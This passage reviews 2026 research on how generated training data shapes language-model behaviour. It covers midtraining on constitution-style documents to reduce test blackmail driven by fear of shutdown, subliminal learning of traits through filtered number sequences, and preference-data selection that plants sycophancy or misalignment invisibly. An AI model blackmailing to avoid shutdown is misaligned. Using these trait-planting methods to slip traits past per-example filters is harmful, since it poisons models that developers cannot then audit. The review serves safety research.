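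It isn't clear that the advice data transferred better because it was less like the test. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved in 19% of trials, hardly better than with no training. The set of similar dilemmas was not rewritten this way, so the two datasets differ in both the situations and the quality of the answers.

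In another experiment, researchers trained a pretrained model on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats, without using any conversations about dilemmas. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt with blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and tests, and the company used an older version of its audit.

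### Documents that explain the intended behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their toy example shows how identical fine-tuning data can lead to different behaviour. They wrote two documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, one as a taste for affordable things and the other as a taste for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on generated texts discussing the first document and another copy on texts discussing the second, then gave both the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

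They then applied the method to blackmail-style tests, using documents that explained why an AI should not act on a fear of being shut down. Training on these documents and then on example conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations with written-out reasoning cut it to 48% and 14% respectively, though with enough of these conversations Qwen3-32B did about as well as it had with documents. Three of the researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so this is not an independent replication.

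OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much weaker result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 generated documents, about 340 million tokens, that described AIs choosing to behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. On tests where the model had to act as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average. In conversations, the copy trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

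Differences in design may explain the conflict. OpenAI did no safety training after training on the documents, to isolate their effect. Li and colleagues, however, found that documents alone achieved far less than documents combined with example conversations. OpenAI's documents also contained stories about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described the principles the model itself was supposed to hold.

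### Subliminal learning

All the data so far showed the behaviour somewhere, even if a filter missed it. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is a proposed route by which generated data could pass on a trait without showing it at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
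2. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student, which never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

This goes beyond inheriting a generator's style, which is visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and a simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why that matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and Δ the change that gave the teacher its trait. For a small Δ, the teacher's output on an input x differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

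$$\eta J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta\big) = \eta \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if x has nothing to do with cats. The argument fails if the student's starting point is different from the teacher's, because the student would then have a different $J_x$ and differ from the teacher in many other ways. Even with the same starting point, the movement may be too small to change behaviour.

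Researchers disagree about what happens in real language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. The vector's side effects on number sequences are specific to each model, which would explain why traits fail to transfer between models. Steering OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5 had produced with the same trait.

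*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the signal to a few tokens in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers, and that masking these tokens mostly removed the effect.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only when they trained a small LoRA add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With one LoRA setting, a student of a teacher model that favoured wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out.

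Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in much broader conditions, including when all the parameters were trained. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows this count and the median gain in that probability among those students, in percentage points.

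| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared origin, but it is much weaker without one. Most of the students had 160 million parameters, and the traits were simple preferences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

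Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. These produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. When frequencies transmit the trait, a developer could in principle detect it by comparing whole datasets, but a filter that checks one example at a time would miss it.

These findings weaken one conclusion from the Gemini study. Google DeepMind counted its results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, had different starting weights. If some transfer can happen between models with different starting weights, that difference doesn't rule out subliminal learning. A better argument against subliminal learning is that a few hundred questions about dates or role-play accounted for most of the effect, whereas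 a subliminal signal should be spread across unrelated answers.

### Hidden traits in selected data

Selection can also pass on a trait that no single example displays. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from existing preference data and choose an instruction s, such as an order to answer in Spanish. For each question q and answer a, they compute how much the instruction raises the probability that a model gives to the answer:

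$$\Delta(q,a) = \log p(a \mid s, q) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

One data selection method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and keeps the pairs with the largest difference. None of the original data is in Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected pairs answers in Spanish. Each pair correlates only slightly with the instruction to answer in Spanish, but the correlations add up over thousands of pairs. Unlike most subliminal learning from number sequences, the effect transfers well to students from other model families.

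The same method can instil harmful traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for either sycophancy or misalignment. Training on the selected pairs produced more of the chosen trait than training on a random subset.

Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on supervised fine-tuning data, which tends to be less varied. In both studies the researchers set out to plant the trait, and neither study tested whether an ordinary selection rule can plant one by accident. But many ordinary rules also rank examples by a model's probabilities, so a developer cannot assume that a selected dataset is free of hidden traits just because people wrote all its examples.
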